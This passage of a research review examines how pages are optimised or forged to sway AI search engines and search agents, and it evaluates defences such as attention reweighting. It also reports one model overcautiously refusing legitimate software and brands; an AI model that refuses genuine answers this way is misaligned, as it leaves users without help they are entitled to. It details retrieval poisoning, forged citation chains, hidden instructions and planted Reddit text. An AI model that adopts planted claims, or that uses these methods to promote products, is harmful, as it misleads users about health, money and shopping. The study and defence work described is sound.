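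Even that test couldn't show how manipulators would respond to the new weight. But a trial with fixed passages can show what they would gain by adding a cue. In seven of the eight models, adding the words "verified source" reversed between 45% and 88% of correct answers.

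## Attack experiments that optimise pages to be believed

The words "verified source" had a large effect partly because the experimenters put them directly into the model's input. A manipulator must first get the search step to retrieve the page, and then the model must cite it and adopt its claim in the answer. An edit that helps at one stage can hurt at another. Being cited is a weaker result than being believed, because an answer can cite a page for a minor detail or to reject it.

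Experiments on optimised pages measure different stages, which explains much of their apparent disagreement about whether fake references pay.

### The first optimisation experiment

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO*. They assembled 10,000 questions, including real Bing and Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford college and questions written by GPT-4. They collected the text of the top five Google results for each question, and GPT-3.5 wrote an answer that cited those pages. They then picked one of the five pages for each question at random, had a language model edit it in nine different ways, and compared the resulting answers on 1,000 of the questions.

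Their main measure is a page's share of the answer. It counts the words in the sentences that cite the page, gives more weight to sentences near the start, and scales the five pages' scores to add up to 100.

| Edit | Share of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7 | +28% |
| Add citations | 24.6 | +27% |
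| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Adopt an authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Repeat keywords from the question | 17.7 | −8% |

GPT-3.5 gave more space to pages with cues that readers take as signs of accuracy, but it may not have trusted those pages more. More fluent prose gained as much as added citations, though fluency is weak evidence that a page is true. Because the measure counts words, quotations and statistics could also raise a page's share just by giving the model more to repeat. Aggarwal and colleagues did not consider the gain from an authoritative tone significant, and they concluded that these systems were already fairly robust to it.

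This helps reconcile their results with those of Wan and colleagues, who found that adding references to a passage did not make a model more likely to adopt its answer to a yes-or-no question. References may get a page more space in an answer without making its claims more persuasive.

The experiment put few limits on what the editing model could invent. The researchers describe the added citations as coming from credible sources, but a language model wrote them, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* criticises the lack of any strong requirement that they be true. In one example, the editing model attributed a figure for Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132%. GPT-3.5 had only the supplied text, so it could not have checked whether such a group exists.

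Aggarwal and colleagues also edited all five pages at once. Adding citations to every page raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115% on average and cut that of the top-ranked page by 30%. The visibility shares always add up to 100, so whatever one page gains, the others lose. Aggarwal and colleagues welcomed the result as a chance for small websites to compete with large ones. But if the search engine had good reasons for its ranking, the citations moved attention from better pages to worse ones.

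A smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, gave similar results. Adding quotations raised a page's share from 24.1 to 29.1, and adding statistics raised it to 26.2. The researchers uploaded the pages to Perplexity as files, so this test also skipped retrieval. Neither test included a defence, so neither shows how well an attacker could adapt to one.

### What later studies changed

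In the 2026 survey, Olivier Martinez reviewed 45 studies published up to that July. He rejects the popular claim that optimisation raises visibility by 40%, because that figure is the largest gain on one measure, for pages that the model had already received. He finds strong support for two factors, a page's relevance to the question and how early it comes in the model's input. He finds null or negative results for keyword stuffing, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, and weak support for an authoritative tone.

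Martinez rates the support for references and statistics as moderate to strong, which is stronger than the support for tone. He groups them with definitions, prices and other facts that a model can easily extract from a page. He says the facts should be true and suit the question, but this is advice to honest authors. He warns that an invented statistic may also make a model more likely to reuse a page.

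Generic edits looked less effective once researchers tested them on more subjects and against competitors. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto and colleagues, 2025) tested such edits on about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents, in both question answering and product recommendation. It measured a page's position in the order of citations rather than its share of the answer's words. Only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject gave a significant gain, none of them in question answering. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, one to three significant gains would be expected by chance even if no edit worked. Moving a page higher in the model's input improved its citation position more than most rewrites did, and the gains from rewriting shrank as more pages adopted it.

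Puerto and colleagues limit their conclusions to legitimate edits. They say that testing malicious edits would require an attacker who adapts, so their results don't show that lying is ineffective.

According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most research in the field still gives the model a fixed set of pages, which leaves out retrieval. Kim and colleagues' SAGEO Arena instead searches 171,003 documents and ranks the results again before a model answers. Rewriting the body of a page to attract citations made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 16% less likely to survive the second ranking, and reduced final citations by 6%.

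An edit can make a model more likely to cite a page once it is retrieved, yet lower the page's overall chance of being cited. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a page has a 50% chance of being retrieved and the model cites it 30% of the time when it is retrieved. Its overall chance of being cited is 15%. An edit that raises the citation rate to 36% looks like a 20% improvement in a test where the retrieved pages are fixed. If the same edit lowers the chance of retrieval to 40%, the overall chance of being cited falls to 14.4%.

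The 2023 experiment and the later studies mostly measured different things. The 2023 experiment estimated the effect of editing a page after retrieval, when nobody else was editing and GPT-3.5 was the reader. Later studies added retrieval, competitors and newer models, but didn't separate the effect of each. Optimisation still works under something like the original conditions. AutoGEO, described in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), learns which edits to make instead of following fixed recipes, and Martinez cites an average gain of 36% for it when the model has already received the five pages.

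Measurement noise is a further reason to distrust small gains on real products. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticises the 2023 paper for giving no confidence intervals, and reports that for a website's share of citations in OpenAI's SearchGPT, intervals 5 to 7 percentage points wide are common. This objection matters less for an average over 1,000 questions than for a single site, where an owner or a manipulator could easily mistake luck for a successful edit. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests edits on the whole process at once, by publishing rewritten product pages on the open web and observing how commercial engines rank them.

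### How often search agents endorse forged pages

Manipulators want visibility so that people will buy a product or believe a claim. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured that outcome directly in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They tested 13 models acting as search agents, which decide when to search and when to answer. The 44 questions covered health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements to take for type 2 diabetes. For each question, the researchers chose a target for the attacker to promote, such as a fictional supplement called GlucoBalance Pro.

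When a model searched, the researchers' software returned ten saved Google results, with forged pages replacing the top one or three. The first search always returned the forgeries, so the experiment tested whether models believed them, but not whether a real search would find them. An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the target, even with a caveat such as "consult your doctor". Without forged pages, none of the 13 models recommended a target in any of its 44 runs.

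GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the forged sources, which had fictional web addresses, authors and document identifiers. It kept the background facts true, so that only the claim about the product was false. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as an average over all 13 models and separately for two of them.

| Type of forgery | Average | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
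| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Hidden text that states false evidence | 2.4 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| False claim in the search snippet only | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| One page with forged authority | 14.2 | 18.2 | 27.3 |
| Three pages that agree | 24.8 | 27.3 | 72.7 |
| Three pages, with an authority that the others cite | 37.2 | 29.5 | 65.9 |

The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a forgery, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of attacks, compared with 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither price nor size fully explains this, since the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro still endorsed forgeries in 21.2% of attacks.

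A forged authority did far better than hidden text or a false snippet, which suggests that looking reliable helps. But the experiment doesn't settle this, because none of the six types put the same recommendation on an ordinary visible page without credentials or academic formatting. Any page at the top of the results that clearly recommended the product might have achieved some of the 14.2%.

Two kinds of attack each put three forged pages in the search results. In one, the pages seemed independent, and in the other, a review cited an institutional page and a forum post cited both. The chain of citations did better by about 12 percentage points on average, though it did slightly worse on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. References therefore seem to have helped the attack when the cited page was also in front of the model. A model that trusts a reference more when it leads to a real page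 would trust this chain too, because the planted page does exist in the search results.

Agreement between pages was also effective on its own. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two apparently independent pages and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single forged authority made almost no difference, whereas repeated tables had a large effect in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. Chen and colleagues placed their copies among ordinary search results and used a different model, and either could explain why the results differ.

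Placing three forged pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference. The survey's strong support for a position effect concerns which page a model cites first, so the two results do not conflict. With only 44 questions per condition, a moderate effect could also have gone undetected.

#### What the credibility score rewards

A second language model, which did not know about the attack, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how credible it seemed. It was instructed to consider whether the answer cited sources, acknowledged uncertainty, stayed consistent, showed knowledge of the subject and avoided overconfidence, but not to judge whether the answer was correct. An answer therefore earned a higher score for the same easily copied features that a forger puts on a page.

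The outside judge gave answers that endorsed the target an average credibility score of 0.39, compared with 0.79 for answers that did not. It apparently detected something wrong with recommendations of an unknown brand. On consumer technology questions, the models that wrote the corrupted answers scored them 0.61 on average, while the outside judge scored them 0.30. Asking a model to review its own answer for credibility would therefore have missed much of the damage.

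Of the attacks that used a citation chain but did not win a recommendation, 15% still shifted the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

#### Robust models and their mistakes

The two most robust models avoided the forgeries in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the forged pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, averaging 1.4 searches per question, and seems to have relied more on information from its training.

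Claude and GPT-5.4-mini failed in different ways when Chen and colleagues switched to ten scenarios about add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that the models might not have known well. With genuine search results, Claude denied in eight of the ten that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was legitimate, and it gave a useful answer in none. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When three forged pages promoted a fictional add-on, Claude rejected it every time and GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it every time. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they show that a model can have a low endorsement rate because it distrusts true pages as well as false ones.

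The researchers also gave three of the weaker models a defensive prompt that told them to rank sources by quality and to require two or three independent sources. The prompt reduced the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. The attacker did not adapt the forged pages to the prompt. Even so, the citation chain's success rate on Gemini rose slightly, from 65.9% to 68.2%. Three forged pages from different kinds of source already appear to satisfy the requirement for independent sources.

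### False evidence in health questions

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) also measured belief, but on questions with established answers. It used 49 questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of shared search tests. The 22 from 2020 were about COVID-19 treatments, and the 27 from 2021 were about other treatments, such as zinc supplements in pregnancy. Human assessors had already sorted web pages on each question into helpful and harmful, based on their correctness and credibility.

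The researchers gave six models a question with one page and checked whether the answer agreed with the medical evidence. They used pages written by people and false pages that a language model had produced for an earlier study. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the 2021 questions in their original wording.

| Page supplied | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
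| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 70.4 |
| Helpful page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| Harmful page written by people | 37.7 | 43.4 | 36.0 |
| Harmful page rewritten by a model | 60.7 | 55.9 | 58.5 |
| Helpful page with its claims reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 |
| False page written from scratch | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Reversing the claims on a helpful page tests borrowed credibility fairly directly, because assessors had judged the original page credible. The reversed pages misled the models only slightly more often than ordinary harmful pages did. Rewriting a harmful page in a different style made it less effective, but this comparison is rough because the two sets covered different numbers of pages per question.

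By far the most damaging pages were those a model wrote from scratch, given only the question and the wrong answer to argue for. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute the damage to the pages' fluency, confidence and broader coverage. But the pages also addressed the exact question and took a clear side, so relevance could explain the result equally well, as it did for the edits that raised win-rates in ConflictingQA. The researchers did not test the effect of references separately, and the false pages could include any misleading evidence the model produced. They also did not test any defence, although the earlier study had designed the false pages to get past filters and rank well.

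A model that receives a single page may treat agreeing with it as part of the task, so some of these drops may overstate how much the models believed the pages. But adding a second, accurate page only partly restored accuracy. When the user's question leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time with one false page written from scratch. Adding an accurate page raised this to between 39% and 45%, depending on the order of the pages, still well below the 92.5% it reached with no pages. It was almost always right with eight accurate passages and two false ones, and almost always wrong with two accurate passages and eight false ones.

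In another test, a ranking model chose the ten passages. For the 2021 questions, about 94% of the chosen passages came from the false pages that the language model had produced, and GPT-4.1 was right 13% of the time. This is some evidence about retrieval, but the false pages already made up about 77% of the documents, so the ranking model only raised a share that was already high.

The models resisted false pages better on the COVID-19 questions. With a page written from scratch, GPT-5 answered 31.1% of these questions correctly, compared with 2.6% of those on the other treatments. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because developers trained models more carefully on pandemic misinformation. If so, a model's existing knowledge protects it on well-known controversies but much less on obscure questions, where users are also least able to notice a mistake.

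### Heeding and ignoring the cues under attack

If models heed reliability cues, people can gain by faking them, as critics say. Adding citations and statistics gave a page a larger share of GPT-3.5's answer, whether or not they were true, and a chain of invented citations was the most successful forgery against most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested. But it is uncertain how much adding references to a single page helps once the page has to compete for retrieval. The manipulators who gained most controlled several pages that supported each other. Publishing those pages takes more work than adding a footnote, though a language model can do most of it.

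These experiments don't show whether rewarding a cue leads more people to fake it, because none of the researchers changed how much weight a model gives a cue and then observed how page authors responded.

The claim that ignoring the cues prevents gaming is weaker, because forged pages can also succeed by agreeing with one another. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, replacing the citation chain with three separate endorsements lowered the average success rate from 37% to 25%. This drop is a rough estimate of how much a model could gain by ignoring who cites whom, and it leaves about two-thirds of the successful attacks in place. The estimate may even be generous, because the three separate pages included forged institutional and news sources.

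## Manipulation found in live AI search systems

On the live web, a manipulator's page has to compete in a real search engine with other pages on the subject. Most people who have publicly shown they can manipulate AI search systems chose subjects that hardly anyone had written about, or used sites that those systems already trusted. Few relied on a scholarly tone or a long list of references.

### One page about a hot-dog contest

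In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place, and filled the list with invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear. He told Kendra Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a *Scientific American* podcast, that Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini copied his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim, though it may not have found the page yet.

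Germain faked few reliability cues. His article included specific details, such as a named event and a count of 7.5 hot dogs, and its title closely matched the question he planned to ask. It also showed an obvious sign of bias, since he had put himself at the top. Gizmodo found no search interest in the subject in Google's data, so the article had almost no competition. Germain also wrote a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, with invented names and police departments. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, repeated the claims when Pierre-Louis searched for them during the interview.

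Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, and failed. Germain thinks the main reason was that more pages mentioned him by then, including several blog posts and his BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false. If he is right, his article helped the false claim, much as repeated tables swayed the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. But this was a single attempt, and Notopoulos was also competing with a claim that the chatbots had already picked up.

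The answers later changed. When Gizmodo asked, Google replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating. ChatGPT, when pressed for real data, dismissed the claim and linked to Germain's page and the follow-up coverage. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies corrected these answers by hand or the systems retrieved the debunking on their own.

Germain also found companies using similar methods to sell things. A brand of cannabis gummies got AI answers to describe its products as "free from side effects", and answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey drew on press releases from the clinics they ranked highly. Another answer relied on a fake study that a company had put online about its medical product, the clearest example in his reporting of a faked scholarly cue. Blog posts in which companies rank themselves first are more common and don't require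 faking anything. Germain cites research in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited such a post about 44% of the time.

### A championship with two sources

Ron Stoner describes on his website how he got several chatbots to name him world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a card game that has no world championship as far as he knows. He registered 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release, written by a language model, claiming he had won the title in Munich. He then added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article, citing only his own site. The work took about twenty minutes.

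Stoner faked a reference, an official-looking domain name and corroboration, and he relied on Wikipedia's reputation. Reading a reference usually justifies giving it more weight, but reading this one would only have confirmed the claim in detail. To detect the manipulation, the model would also have had to notice that the Wikipedia paragraph was based entirely on the press release, so the two pages amounted to one source. Stoner suggests treating similar phrasing on different pages as a sign of copying.

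He picked the subject because he wouldn't have to contradict anyone. He estimated that only about ten pages on the internet had meaningful information about it. The Wikipedia paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until minutes after he published his account in 2026.

### Comments on pages that agents already read

A manipulator can also add text to a busy website, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) showed in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents split a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. Running many searches may not protect them from a single bad page, because the same few pages can keep coming back. This happened when the researchers gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as investment advice and restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved led to user-generated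 content, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, which the public can write or edit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

The researchers' software let the agent's searches run normally and added short promotional text to a chosen page whenever the search engine returned it, so nothing on the real web changed. In one test, they added a sentence recommending Sol Azteca, a nonexistent restaurant near Austin, to the search snippet for a Reddit thread. The agent's report then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

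| Where the researchers added text | Reports that named the promoted item |
|---|---|
| The search snippet for one page | 38–51% |
| The snippets for several pages | 42–62% |
| Complete Reddit threads, making up at most 4% of the text | 30–53% |

These rates cover only runs in which the search engine returned an altered page. For a single altered page, that happened in 57–76% of runs, so the text would have affected roughly 22–39% of all reports. The true figure could be higher, because Zhang and colleagues also say that 38–51% of reports cited the altered page, without limiting this to those runs.

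The sentence about Sol Azteca had no references, statistics or named authority. It influenced the agent because it was in a thread that the agent already used. This can also happen when nobody is trying to manipulate the system. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

After press coverage of an early version of the study, a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that it was under attack and changed its moderation rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the possible damage with 460 high-risk supplement questions adapted from related communities. Altering one page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without altering the real web, but they examined the agents' citations. On the 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's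 reports led to user-generated content.

### Google's spam policy

Google used to define search spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its systems into ranking content highly. In May 2026 it added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition, according to Search Engine Land's comparison of the two versions. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and notes that Google was clarifying the scope of existing rules. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

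In the theory's terms, a penalty gives people more to lose by faking a cue but does not change the cue's weight. The penalty works only if Google detects the manipulation, which is difficult when a false page looks like an ordinary press release. It also applies only to Google's own search results and AI answers.

Under the same policy, Google generally presumes that each page on a site, including a new one, matches the site's overall quality. This is a reasonable use of a source label, but it helps anyone who can post on a respected site. Google prohibits placing content on a site mainly to exploit its ranking, but its examples of acceptable practice include forums, comment sections and press-release services. Other spam rules still apply there, such as the one against forum comments with optimised links, but the sentence about Sol Azteca in the Reddit attack had no link.

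### Fake shops

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was linking to copies of the websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) describes sites that imitated the look of the brands, offered discounts of up to 80%, and took payment details without sending any goods. The faked cue was the appearance of the real shop. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* explains that scammers had an opening because Russell & Bromley had stopped trading as an independent retailer. Ask Silver suspects that the scammers planted pages for ChatGPT to find, but they may equally have built the shops to catch people using ordinary search engines.

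In September 2026, the anti-counterfeiting company Podqi and the AI search analytics company Gauge ran a larger test. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same prewritten shopping questions about 151 brands and collected 2,265 answers from each (unwire.hk, *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成*, 2026). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, 2026). Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site.

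Podqi's broad "risky" category contained 718 domains, of which 351 were fraudulent and 367 were inactive, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. An inactive domain can't defraud shoppers unless someone registers it later, so the share of answers that recommended a working fake shop was probably below 5%.

The errors follow a similar pattern to the other cases. Risky sites were most common, at 16%, in answers to questions about regional websites or overseas delivery. ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* reports that the chatbots sometimes presented an unofficial site as a brand's regional shop when the brand had no shop in that country. Risky sites were about half as common for well-known brands as for lesser-known ones. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company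 Netcraft asked four AI services for the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retailers, and found malicious links in only 1.7% of 2,905 answers. Netcraft's definition is narrower than Podqi's, but large brands also have many genuine pages for a search engine to find.

An earlier demonstration used online documentation, a cue that fits technical subjects. In slides for the USENIX Security conference, Luo (2025) describes how a fake digital-currency platform with its own documentation misled AI search engines. Some of these systems also identified a phishing site as the official one.

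### What AI search systems cite on ordinary questions

These cases show what determined people can do, while audits examine which sources AI systems normally cite. For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where users answer one another's questions on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They chose communities where companies have a reason to influence opinion, put the questions to ten models from five companies, and compared each citation with the page it led to. A language model did the grading, and its grades agreed well with human annotators' grades on a sample.

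Of the 761,495 citations that the researchers could check, 30.6% misrepresented the source, often by attributing to it a claim it didn't contain. The type of source was unsuitable for the subject of the question in 27.1% of citations, and this rate nearly doubled on topics such as health and money. A personal blog, for example, was unsuitable for a medical question but could be acceptable for cooking. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, companies 21.1%, official institutions 17.5% and research 8.8%.

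No model did well at both choosing suitable sources and representing them accurately. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources only 12.3% of the time but cited unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. Seo and colleagues attribute 88–96% of the variation in citation quality to differences between companies, and suspect that the search systems are the cause. With ten models from five companies, they can't fully separate the effect of the search system from that of each company's training.

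They also report that in the worst case, 90% or more of responses had at least one misleading citation. This sounds worse than it is because responses had about seven checkable citations on average. If 30.6% of citations misrepresent their source, about 92% of responses with seven citations would contain at least one misleading citation by chance, so the figures for individual citations are more informative.

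The suitability score is based on the type of source, so it doesn't measure source quality as defined here. On a medical question, it would fail an accurate blog but pass an official page that contains errors. The audit also missed many forums because they blocked the researchers' software, so Seo and colleagues consider their failure rates conservative. They didn't try to identify manipulated pages.

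In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran a detector on 19,154 pages that AI search engines had cited, and it labelled about 16% as AI-generated. For Microsoft's Copilot, the share was 27.8%. Of the 6,258 domains, 28.0% had at least one such page, and the 35 domains with the most supplied only about a quarter of them.

These figures depend on the detector's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written pages and caught every AI-written one, the true share would be about 12%. The researchers also couldn't retrieve 27.1% of the cited addresses. More importantly, an AI-written page may be accurate, and its author may not be trying to influence a chatbot. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows that AI search engines already cite many pages whose authors could have produced fluent, neutral prose with almost no effort.

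### Whether weight on source quality would have helped

A model that gave more weight to source quality would probably have resisted the fake shops. It could have checked whether the brand's own site linked to the supposed regional shop and how old the domain was. Self-promotional blog posts would also have less influence if models gave less weight to sources that benefit from a particular answer.

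Extra weight would have helped much less with the hot-dog contest, because no better page existed. At most, it could have made the model less confident, leading it to attribute the ranking to Germain's own website or decline to answer. But a model that judged sources by their authors' records might have trusted the article more, since Germain was a BBC reporter.

Some systems hold back when they find little evidence. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test in which Ahrefs, which sells search-optimisation tools, invented a brand called Xarumei and asked chatbots leading questions about it. Early in the test, Gemini often refused to treat Xarumei as real because it couldn't find the brand. Two versions of ChatGPT gave good answers to 53 or 54 of the 56 questions, partly by using the brand's website. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions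 and confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. But caution can also cause errors, as Chen and colleagues found when Claude wrongly denied that some genuine software was legitimate.

A model that relied more on a site's overall record would have been more likely to accept Stoner's paragraph about the invented championship, because Wikipedia is a good source on most subjects. The model needed to evaluate the paragraph by its only reference.

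Reddit poses a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that removing all user-generated content blocked their attack but made the reports worse, because the threads also contain information that the agents need. A single weight for the whole site can't distinguish an established contributor's comment from one that a stranger posted yesterday.

### How common manipulation is

Germain and Stoner both wanted to show that a trick works, and chose subjects where it was likely to. People seldom report fakes that no chatbot repeated, so successes are overrepresented. These successes are also weak evidence about broader questions. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions about what to use. An invented champion of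 an obscure game, who has to appear only when someone asks about that game, is therefore probably easier to plant than a fake supplement that has to appear when someone asks which supplement to take.

Tests by companies count failures as well as successes, but the companies choose the questions, and some sell protection against the problem they measure. They also differ in what they report. The marketing agency Fractl found that AI models recommended a company Fractl had invented in up to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). The average rate may be far lower. About half of the recommended brands changed when Fractl asked the same question twice, so a single answer is weak evidence of what other users would see.

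Podqi's questions were not a sample of what shoppers ask. The everyday rate of risky sites is probably lower than the 9% it found overall if shoppers rarely ask about regional websites, but it could be higher if they ask mostly about small brands. A newly planted page also can't affect answers that a chatbot gives without searching. In one study covered by the same survey as the startup research, ChatGPT did this in 57.8% of repeated runs. A reliable estimate would need a random sample of real conversations, with someone checking each cited site, and only the companies that run the chatbots have records of those conversations.

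## Defences that reweight, check or replace the cues

A developer can start defending a model without knowing how common manipulation is. Any defence has to pass the two tests from the first section: answers should be accurate when pages are honest and stay accurate after manipulators adapt. None of the experiments below tries a defence against a manipulator who knows about it, so we have to judge the second test mostly from how each defence works and what it would take to get round it.

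### Giving doubtful pages less attention

The simplest defence is to score each page for credibility and delete those with low scores, but this also removes whatever those pages got right. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps every page and reduces the attention the model pays to doubtful ones.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Components called attention heads give each token in the input a share of attention, and each head's shares add up to 100%. CrAM first rescales the credibility scores so that the lowest-scoring page gets 0 and the highest gets 1. In certain heads, it then multiplies each token's share by its page's rescaled score and adjusts the shares so that they add up to 100% again. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to a false page with a rescaled score of 0, 40% to an accurate page with a score of 1, and 20%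 to the question, which always has a score of 1. After the change, the head gives 0% to the false page, 67% to the accurate page and 33% to the question.

To choose the heads, the researchers took 100 questions, each with several accurate pages and one false one, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. They then hid the false page from one head at a time and measured how much that probability changed. A fall from 60% to 55% meant that the head contributed 5 points to the error. They ranked the heads by average contribution and used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to adjust. Most heads made almost no difference. Adjusting every head did worse than adjusting only the selected ones, by 12.9 points for Llama 3 on one of the two question sets.

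Deng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 trivia questions from that set, TriviaQA, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. For each question, the models saw four relevant Wikipedia passages and one false news story, which GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions each model answered with exactly the right words.

| Pages and defence | Qwen1.5 (7B) | Llama 2 (13B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
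|---|---|---|---|
| Four accurate pages | 55.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| One false page added, no defence | 25.0 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| Low-scoring pages deleted, GPT-3.5's scores | 49.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| CrAM, GPT-3.5's scores | 52.1 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
| CrAM, perfect scores | 52.9 | 59.9 | 64.4 |

CrAM and deletion both recovered most of the lost accuracy, with deletion coming within 1.8 to 4.5 points of CrAM. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a good score, regardless of how the model used it. Writing the scores into the prompt was less dependable, raising Llama 3's accuracy from 36.8% to 49.5% but lowering Llama 2's from 28.0% to 20.5%.

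Credibility-aware generation trains a model on examples that include a credibility score for each page, so that it learns to use the scores. Deng and colleagues compared CrAM with a version of Llama 2 that Pan and colleagues had trained this way, and CrAM did better with one, two or three false pages. The main measure penalises long answers, which the trained model tends to give, but CrAM still did better in most comparisons when any answer containing the right words counted as correct. CrAM also needs no training, only a set-up that took under 43 minutes for each set of questions.

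#### Where the score comes from

In this experiment, GPT-3.5 scored each passage from 0 to 10 by comparing it with the model's own knowledge. In principle, this checks the claims themselves, so it avoids the problem of fakeable cues. Given one accurate passage and one false one, GPT-3.5 scored the accurate one higher about 80% of the time.

Two features of the test probably inflated this scorer's results. The questions were trivia, which a language model can often answer without a passage. Every accurate passage came from Wikipedia and every false one imitated a CNN news story, so the scorer could have separated them partly by genre. For an obscure supplement or a card-game championship, the scorer would have no useful knowledge and would have to rely on how plausible and professional the page seemed, which is why manipulators choose such subjects.

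CrAM's rescaling can also make a mistaken score worse. If four honest pages score 7, 8, 8 and 8 and a polished forgery scores 10, the rescaled scores are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. The selected heads would ignore one honest page, give the others a third of their usual influence and give the forgery its full influence. The formula also gives the lowest-scoring page a zero when all the pages are good, so a 7 among 9s and 10s is ignored just as a 1 would be. Deng and colleagues' tests of CrAM always included at least one false page, so they don't show how much accuracy CrAM loses when every page is honest.

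The method could still help a developer commit to a low weight for some cue, since adjusting attention doesn't require retraining the model. But it adjusts a page's influence on the answer only indirectly. Scaling the page's attention by 0.59 doesn't scale its influence by the same factor, so the developer would have to measure the effect on answers.

### Following a reference

A model can also make a cue harder to fake by checking it. For example, a blog post might claim that calmaroot, a made-up herb, halves the number of night-time leg cramps, and give three references.

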